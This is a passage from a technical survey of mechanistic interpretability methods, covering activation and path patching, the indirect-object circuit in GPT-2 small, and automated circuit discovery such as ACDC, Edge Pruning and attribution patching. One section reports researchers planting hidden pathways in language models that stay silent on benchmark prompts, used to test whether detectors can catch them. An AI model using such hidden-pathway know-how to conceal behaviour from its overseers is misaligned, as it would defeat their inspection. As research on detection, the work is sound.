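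That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives the full output of 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy example is therefore weak evidence for either side.

The objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 small choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component rarely changes an answer alone, but that three components with effects of this size would change it. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any other pair.

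They also concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, in which case the patch would have separated them. They consider this unlikely, since their argument predicts such directions in every MLP layer that lies between two communicating components. The result with random weights supports their view. Both groups agree that the name-order information is in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching along a trained direction gives the intended answer in about 70–75% of cases.

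### States that no prompt produces

In the two-number example, the network never reaches the patched state (0, 1) by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that these "divergent" states are common. Suppose the natural activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that exhaustive patching of this kind produces points outside almost any region of natural activations, except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured divergence in three popular methods, including distributed alignment search.

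Divergence can be harmless. If a change v to the activation h satisfies Wv = 0, where W is the next weight matrix, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's result is the same. The divergence then doesn't undermine a claim about what the layer computes overall, but it may undermine a claim about the layer's individual weights.

Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not activate. They build a small network with a unit that adds the first two of its four inputs, subtracts the other two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero on all four.

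A common intervention adds the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B activation. For (0, 0, 1, 0) this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit now outputs 0.5. The network changes its answer to A, as intended, but the two units that normally identify class A both stay at zero. The same patched state can also cause an unrelated answer in another context, so a patch that looks safe on one set of prompts may be unsafe on others.

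In a real network, nobody knows which successful patches work this way. So in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit responds only when a signal exceeds its highest value on any benchmark prompt, so the models' normal behaviour stays the same. They could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, and choosing "he" or "she".

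Liu and Chen then tested ways to detect successes that depend on a planted pathway. They score each detector by the probability that it ranks such a success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. One obvious detector measures how far the patched activation is from natural activations. Their own method reruns the network with every later MLP neuron held within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. A variant first moves the neurons' joint activity closer to natural examples.

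| Detector | Pathway pushes single neurons out of range | Each neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving joint activity closer to natural examples, then holding | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than chance as a detector, because the successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen treat the high scores in the middle column as sanity checks, since holding neurons in range tests for exactly what the pathways in that column do. No detector is reliable across models and tasks when only the combination of neuron values is unnatural.

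Training a direction made the problem worse. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range, 81–100% of newly trained directions' successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unnatural downstream activity during training reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught 80–94% of the planted cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of the other planted cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task depended on out-of-range activity when Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions.

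### Effects that depend on the rest of the run

Even an activation copied whole and unaltered enters a run in which everything else comes from a different prompt. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use this to explain exactly how noising and denoising differ. Noising measures clean − noised, and denoising measures denoised − corrupted, where each word stands for the output of that run. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

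interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

In the earlier example of heads A and B, if the right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the interaction is 1 when both heads are needed and −1 when either one is enough.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on its size:

|interaction| ≤ ‖change in component‖ · ‖change in everything that bypasses it‖ · maximum curvature

The changes are the differences between the two prompts' activations, and the curvature measures how far the rest of the network's response is from linear. When the prompts are similar, the changes are small and can interact only a little. This explains why Vig and colleagues found that effects nearly added up when they changed "she" to "he".

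When the two prompts are less similar, noising and denoising can rank heads very differently. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996 (1 means the same order). For the Mary and John task with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The name mover head with the largest denoising effect, 2.575, had a noising effect of 0.294. Denoising, in turn, ranked eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name outside the top 26, while noising ranked all nine inside it.

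Using more similar prompts does not solve this. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, the two rankings nearly agree. But none of the four induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit then ranks in the top 26 under noising, because both prompts contain a repeated name.

Interactions between groups of heads can be just as large. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads increase the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

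### Checks before drawing a conclusion

Before claiming that a head is unimportant, a researcher should compare its direct effect with the effect of ablating it. If the two differ, freezing later components at their clean values shows how much of the difference comes from those components responding to the ablation. Some backup heads can be detected only by ablating a whole group of heads. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests, one such head had a noising effect of 0.05 in the intact network and 0.31 without the name movers. Testing every group is impractical, so researchers need some prior idea of which heads do the same job.

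To support a claim about a direction, researchers need to compare patching along it with patching the whole component, and with patching along only the part of the direction that affects later computation. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier components can't bypass it at a given token position. Wu and colleagues add that a trained direction should work on examples it wasn't trained on.

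Grant and colleagues advise reporting any divergence from natural activations that affects later layers, and repeating the patch in other contexts. Holding downstream neurons within their natural range tests more directly whether the answer depends on unusual activity. But this can trigger self-repair, and a negative result is weak evidence unless the same test can detect a planted pathway.

Measuring the interaction takes only four outputs per pair of prompts, and any patching experiment already has two of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* also recommends trying a range of corrupted prompts. If a head ranks high with one kind of corruption and low with another, a claim about its role has to specify which kind was used.

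## Path patching and the first circuits traced by hand

Activation patching replaces a component's output for everything that reads it, so the result combines all the routes from that component to the network's output. Suppose a network computes output = s + r, where r = 2s. On the clean prompt s is 1, so the output is 3. On the corrupted prompt s is 0, so the output is 0. There are three ways to patch the corrupted s into the clean run:

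- Replacing s everywhere gives 0 + 0 = 0, a change of 3.
- Replacing s only on its direct edge to the output gives 0 + 2 = 2, a change of 1.
- Replacing s only on the route through r gives 1 + 0 = 1, a change of 2.

Path patching makes the two narrower replacements. Their separate effects add up to the total here because the output is a sum, but they may not when the routes interact.

### How to patch one path

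Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of the Mary and John task. They choose one attention head as the sender and one or more receivers, each of which is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final residual stream. The procedure takes four runs.

1. The network processes the clean prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. The network processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher saves the sender's output.
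3. The network processes the clean prompt again, but with the sender's output from the corrupted run. The researcher freezes every other attention head at its clean output, while the MLP layers recompute. The researcher then saves the values that reach the receivers.
4. The network processes the clean prompt once more, this time with the sender left alone and the receivers set to the values from step 3. Everything after the receivers recomputes, and the researcher records the logit difference.

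Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route that passes through one of them, but routes through MLP layers stay open. In the toy network, patching the path from s to the output would therefore change the output by 1 if r were an attention head and by 3 if r were an MLP layer. So a "direct" effect in this version of the method can include effects that pass through MLP layers.

### Turning a claim about paths into a test

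Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their hypotheses are lists of the paths from input to output that matter for a behaviour on a stated set of prompts. To test one, they redraw the network as a tree, copying any component that feeds several others until each path has its own copy of the input. The toy network becomes

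output = s₁ + 2s₂

where s₁ feeds the direct path and s₂ feeds the path through r. The paths on the list then receive the original prompt, and all the others receive a replacement prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. They measure how far it falls short with

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect) / (average total effect)

The unexplained effect is the difference between the original output and the output of this test. The total effect is the difference when every path receives the replacement prompt. In the toy network, the hypothesis that only the direct path matters gives an output of 1 instead of 3, so the unexplained effect is 2. The total effect is 3, so the hypothesis explains a third of the behaviour. The hypothesis that only the path through r matters explains two thirds.

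Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer network without MLP layers. On this account, an induction head's query and value come directly from the tokens, and its key comes only from the previous-token head. These paths explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. Letting the queries and keys draw on three recent tokens, so that the heads could match longer phrases, raised it to 55.2%.

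The researchers then looked at which tokens the patched network predicted worse than the original, and found that many were words that had appeared earlier in the text. One of the induction heads also promotes words that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them. Adding the paths for this behaviour brought the total to 73.5%. The standard account describes a real behaviour of these heads, but it omits much of the mechanism and some of the heads' other behaviours.

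A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. If five components compute the same answer and the network takes a majority vote, any three of them explain 100% of the behaviour. The score is also an average, so it can be high even if the hypothesis fails badly on a few prompts. Path patching tests only which paths matter, whereas a more general method, causal scrubbing, also tests claims about what the components compute.

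### Tracing a name back from the output

Wang and colleagues traced the Mary and John circuit backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small. They patched each head's path to the logits with that head's output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Patching head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. At the end of the prompt, these heads directed an average of 59% of their attention to the right name.

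The researchers passed the network's representations of names through the heads' value and output matrices to check that the heads copy what they attend to. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers. Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 increased the logit difference instead, because these "negative name movers" lower the score of the name they attend to.

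The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching paths into their queries revealed four "S-inhibition" heads, where S stands for the subject, John. These heads attend mainly to the second "John", and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first one. They send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in outputs from sentences that changed only one of them, and found that

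logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and "name" is 0 if the signal comes from an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. Position has more than twice the weight of the name in the formula.

The S-inhibition heads get this information from other heads at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", where previous-token heads have recorded that "John" came just before. An induction head would normally make "went" more likely as the next word, but here the S-inhibition heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John".

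| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Give the same signal using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
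| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Mostly copy names if the name movers are missing |

The evidence is weaker for some of these roles than for others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and the researchers did not check the weights to see how duplicate-token heads detect a repetition. The backup heads vary, and only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. The circuit covers only attention heads and leaves every MLP layer running. GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any one MLP layer except the first, but not after losing all the later ones at once.

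### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness alone doesn't reliably show which heads belong in the circuit. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative name movers, the backup heads and the three heads with blurred attention patterns. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full network's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away.

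They therefore added a test of completeness. If a circuit contains everything the network uses, removing the same heads K from both should have a similar effect:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(network without K)|

F is the average logit difference. Suppose a network contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if K is that mechanism, removing K from both the circuit and the network leaves nothing of the circuit, while the network still works because it has the other mechanism.

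The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. They tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets from a greedy search for the worst case. Random sets and whole classes showed that the 13-head circuit was incomplete but gave low scores for the 26-head circuit. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, almost as large as the full network's logit difference of 3.56. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, so the researchers could tell that the circuit was incomplete but couldn't identify what was missing.

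A minimality test checks for unnecessary heads. For each head v, the researchers looked for a set K whose removal makes v matter:

minimality = |F(circuit without K and v) − F(circuit without K)|

The set K is necessary because some heads, such as backup heads, may contribute little until the name movers are removed. Every head scored at least 1% of the full logit difference. This is a weak requirement because the researchers could choose K separately for each head. Later work defines stricter kinds of minimality.

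### Comparing years

Another early circuit found in GPT-2 small relies mainly on MLP layers. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. On average, the model gave valid years 81.7 percentage points more total probability than invalid years. The corrupted prompts changed the start year to one ending in 01, so that almost any two-digit ending would be valid.

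Hanna and colleagues used path patching to trace back from the logits to MLP layers 8 to 11, and from there to seven attention heads. The heads bring the start year to the end of the prompt, and the MLP layers raise the scores of later years. Treating each MLP layer as a separate component let them measure its routes individually. Patching layer 8's direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLP layers lowered it by 39%. For layer 10, patching the direct route lowered performance by 56%, and patching the indirect routes lowered it by 16%. Layer 8 therefore mainly supplies information to later layers, while layer 10 mostly acts on the output directly.

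The probability difference was 72.7 points, about 89% of the original, when only the circuit's paths carried the true start year. The difference fell to −36.6 points when those paths carried the corrupted year and the rest of the network had the true one. The same circuit also produces some of GPT-2 small's mistakes, such as predicting a later year when a prompt gives the year a war ended and calls for the year it started.

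### Prompts the Mary and John circuit does not explain

An average over many prompts can hide failures, so *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which circuits perform worst. The paper paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the network's on every pair. For the Mary and John circuit, the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. The greater-than circuit did better, with an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31, and its top prediction matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

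The Mary and John circuit's worst cases often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit respond to these objects. Their test is harder than the original one because the corrupted prompts could also change the object and the place, and because KL divergence covers every token, not just the two names. The high average is therefore weaker evidence against the circuit than the pattern in its worst failures.

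Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, also found that the object matters, by studying the network's mistakes. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The hand-traced circuit matched the network's choice on 99.5% of the prompts the network got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong.

They then added to the circuit 63 combinations of a head and a token position, chosen to reproduce more mistakes. On 26,000 new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on the other prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of a similar structure, the circuit never reproduced more than about 41%.

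The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original circuit had missed. In 107 of these, replacing the information from the object with information from the word "snack" restored the right name. When Zhang and colleagues held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The heads in the original circuit therefore contribute to the mistakes, but the circuit leaves out inputs that push these heads toward the wrong name. Changing the name movers' keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. Wang and colleagues had not traced these keys, because they expected them to contain little task-specific information.

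The way researchers isolate a circuit can also make it perform better than the full network. GPT-2 small does worse when both names occur twice, as Wang and colleagues predicted from their circuit. But Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit on its own on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), and its logit difference was 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the full network. When the correct name occurred three times, the logit difference was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the network.

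The ablation explains these results. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", and mean ablation removes what they compute at other positions. The later heads therefore receive the information that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, which in effect gives the circuit part of the answer.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which breaks the outputs of attention layers into features, also revised the account of the position signal. It found that the signal encodes whether the repeated name, "John", came before "and" (as in "John and Mary") or after it (as in "Mary and John"). Wang and colleagues had expected the signal to encode mainly the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

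*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds this distinction again. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. Name mover 9.9 belongs to both groups but receives very different signals in each, a difference that a single circuit averaged over both orders hides. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the network relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive, but the grouping does not depend on them.

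### What the same heads do in other text

A label such as "name mover" describes what a head does in one kind of sentence. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied negative name mover 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which helps the network predict "war". An ablation that kept only this behaviour preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output.

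This explains why the head works against the right answer in the Mary and John task. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so head 10.7 suppresses it, which is one instance of the head's main function. If the name movers are removed, there is less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative name movers account for 39% of the network's self-repair in this case.

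Such a close match seems unusual. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool for examining attention heads on ordinary text. They conclude that a head's behaviour there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

One head that Luger and colleagues examined in Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known to help measure the width of a line of text. They found that it also connects the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. These three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's activations, which suggests that they are distinct. When the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that their earlier analysis had not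 shown.

Another head was known to select answers to multiple-choice questions, yet none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It seems to retrieve whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as the next speaker's name in a dialogue. The researchers' best guess is that these are all the same behaviour, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test the description on every example.

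Controlled prompts gave more decisive evidence about a head that connects places. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each saying that five cities are in the same country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the word for the country attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. In ordinary text, however, some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out.

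## Finding circuits automatically

Researchers traced the Mary and John circuit through a long series of patching experiments, deciding after each one which paths to test next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides this kind of study into three steps. First, researchers choose a behaviour, and prompts and a metric that capture it. Next, they decide which parts of the network to treat as components. Finally, they patch repeatedly, removing every component and edge that the behaviour doesn't seem to need. Circuit discovery methods automate the third step, but people still have to write the prompts and work out what the remaining components do.

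Each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges is either in a circuit or not, so there are 2^32,491 possible circuits, too many for any method to test them all. ACDC removes edges one at a time, Edge Pruning trains a mask over all edges at once, and attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole network as the circuit and works backwards from the output.

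1. At each component, ACDC takes the incoming edges in turn.
2. It replaces the value on one edge with the value from the corrupted prompt and runs the circuit.
3. It measures how far the circuit's output is from the full network's, using KL divergence.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge.

The rule for removing an edge is therefore

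KL(network ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(network ‖ circuit) < τ

For example, Conmy and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0575 for the Mary and John task. With this threshold, ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0.30 to 0.33, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.40. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase, so twenty removals that each add 0.05 raise the divergence by 1.

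Every test requires running the circuit on all the prompts again. With 50 prompts, and without separate query, key and value inputs for each head, the search took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit researchers had traced by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On the Mary and John task, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the hand-traced circuit.

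Conmy and colleagues also treated the hand-traced circuits as correct and varied ACDC's threshold to see how well it separated the edges in those circuits from the rest. They scored this by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on the Mary and John task and 0.85 on greater-than. When they instead used logit difference for the first task and probability difference for the second, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46.

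ACDC never found the negative name movers when it used logit difference, because removing one of these heads raises the metric and so makes the head look dispensable. With KL divergence, it found them only at a threshold of about 0.004, and the resulting 443-edge circuit also contained heads that are not in the hand-traced circuit. Conmy and colleagues call the additional heads extraneous, but concede that hand-traced circuits are probably incomplete.

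ACDC can also miss one of two redundant heads. When either head is enough to produce the right answer, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. In one experiment on induction heads, the order of the tests affected the results.

Close agreement with a hand-traced circuit doesn't show that either circuit works. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a four-layer network that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions. ACDC found 34 edges, arranged very similarly to the 37 that other researchers had proposed. The average logit difference was 0.48 for the full network, but −1.7 for ACDC's circuit and −1.6 for the proposed one, so both circuits favoured a wrong name on average. With a lower threshold, ACDC found a 258-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.58.

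Researchers have also used ACDC to study how a model completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", a behaviour that nobody had traced. The search suggested that information about gender travels from the name to the word "is", where late attention heads pick it up. The researchers then confirmed that the heads attend to these positions in runs without patching.

### Training a mask over every edge

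In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) treat the search as an optimisation problem. They look for the circuit whose outputs have the lowest average KL divergence from the full network's, among circuits that leave out at least a chosen fraction of the edges. Gradient descent can't solve this directly because it works in small steps, and an edge is either present or absent.

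Edge Pruning therefore gives each edge a mask that can take any value from 0 to 1. As in the faithfulness test, an edge with a mask of 1 carries its current value, and an edge with a mask of 0 carries its value from the corrupted prompt. A mask of 0.4 mixes 40% of the current value with 60% of the corrupted one. Training changes only the masks, not the network's weights.

A mask of 0.4 doesn't correspond to any circuit, so the method needs to push the masks towards 0 or 1 while still allowing small adjustments. It does this by choosing each mask partly at random:

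1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid( ⅔ · log(u / (1 − u)) + log α ), where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the result to 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Training adjusts a separate log α for each edge. Because of the stretching, the mask is exactly 0 when s is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when s is above 11/12. If log α is 0, the mask is 0 in about 3% of draws. If log α falls to −3, this rises to about 71%. Draws that give a mask between 0 and 1 still provide a gradient, so training can keep adjusting the edge.

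A second term in the training objective controls the size of the circuit:

λ₁(t − q) + λ₂(t − q)²

Here q is the fraction of edges removed and t is a target that rises during training. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ grow while q is below the target, which increases the penalty for keeping too many edges. Bhaskar and colleagues also added a mask for each whole component, because it was otherwise hard to remove enough edges. At the end of training, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns every mask into 0 or 1.

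Edge Pruning uses a lot of memory. A normal transformer adds each component's output to the residual stream immediately, but in Edge Pruning every component reads a different mixture of the earlier outputs, so the method has to store them all separately. Running it on CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, took 32 H100 GPUs.

They studied how this model evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and False". They searched for two circuits, one for when the prompt contained instructions and one for when it contained three worked examples.

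| | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The two circuits share 653 edges, far more than expected by chance, so the model seems to use much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. But accuracy overstates how closely the circuits match the model. With instructions, the circuit's accuracy was within three percentage points of the model's, yet the circuit and the model gave different answers 10% of the time. The researchers examined only a small region of the circuit in detail, so most of it remains unexplained.

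Training a mask can also produce a subnetwork that performs the behaviour in a way the full network doesn't. Conmy and colleagues found signs of this in subnetwork probing, which trains masks over components instead of edges. When they shuffled a network's weights so that it no longer showed the behaviour, subnetwork probing could still bring its output closer to the original network's, especially with zero ablation. They did not test Edge Pruning, which came later.

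### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, avoids running the network separately for each component. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an activation changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations gives an estimate of the effect of patching:

estimated change in L = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here L is the metric, a is the clean activation, a′ is the corrupted one, and the gradient comes from the clean run. The method needs three passes per pair of prompts, regardless of the number of components. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

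The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate, which is often false. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x) outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If x is 2 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, patching lowers x by 3, but the output falls by only 2, from 2 to 0.

| Gradient | Value | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| At the clean point, x = 2 | 1 | −3 |
| At the corrupted point, x = −1 | 0 | 0 |
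| Average along the path from 2 to −1 | 2/3 | −2 |

The true change is −2. The gradient is 1 at the clean point, where the function slopes, and 0 at the corrupted point, where it is flat, so neither gradient alone gives the right estimate. The average along the path does, because the gradient is 1 for two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest. In practice, methods estimate this average from a few points. Five evenly spaced points, ending at the clean one, give an estimated change of −2.4, and ten give −2.1.

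Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. It recovered the hand-traced circuit better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Its individual estimates were poor, though, explaining only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects on the Python documentation task (R² = 0.27). EAP can rank edges usefully even when it misestimates the size of their effects, but its good score depends on treating the hand-traced circuits as correct.

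EAP doesn't work with KL divergence as the metric. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge scores zero.

Hanna and colleagues addressed both this problem and the flat gradients by averaging over several points, a technique called integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, runs the network on mixtures of the two prompts' input embeddings. With m mixtures, the score of the edge from u to v is

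(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L/∂(input to v), where mixture k is corrupted + (k/m)(clean − corrupted)

Hanna and colleagues found that five mixtures were enough. The average in the max(0, x) example is slightly different, because it moves the patched value itself from one end to the other. Doing that for every component in a network takes longer, and they found that it performed about as well.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits based on exact patching effects were still better on some tasks. Both gradient methods' circuits overlapped heavily with the hand-traced ones, so Hanna and colleagues concluded that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness.

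*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with 13 discovery methods and recommends EAP-IG as the default. The library also includes EAP-GP, which replaces EAP-IG's straight path between the prompts with one that adapts to the network's response, and takes about twice as much computation.

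Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the rule for passing scores back through the network. In July 2026, Seth and colleagues still listed their version of RelP as a research feature and had validated it only on GPT-2 and the Mary and John task.

### Components that gradients miss

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested attribution patching as a first filter. A researcher can rank components by their estimated effects, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. This exposes components with exaggerated scores, but it doesn't recover important components with scores near zero. The paper identifies two common causes of these misses.

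One case where the gradient gives a poor estimate is when attention is already close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and gives the first 99.75% of its attention because its score is higher by 6. Small changes in the scores hardly affect this percentage. If patching swaps the two scores, the gradient-based estimate is that attention to the first position will fall by about 3 percentage points, but the actual fall is more than 99.

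The other cause is cancellation. If a component has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5 through later layers, its total effect is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −4.95, which reduces the estimated total to 0.05.

The improved method, AtP*, handles the two cases separately. For queries and keys, it calculates the new attention pattern exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after it. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If one of these passes blocks the layer responsible for the −4.5, that layer no longer cancels most of the direct effect of 5.

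The researchers tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Recalculating the attention patterns produced most of the improvement for attention. Blocking layers helped find some neurons that the standard method had missed, but it helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

They also estimated how large an effect the method could have missed. They patched random groups of the remaining components and compared the groups that contained a given component with those that did not. This gives an upper limit on the missed effect at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. The limit is statistical and assumes that the components' effects roughly add up, so it is weaker than the proven guarantees of some later methods.

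### Correcting for curvature

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error in attribution patching more generally. If patching changes an activation by δ, the true effect is

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

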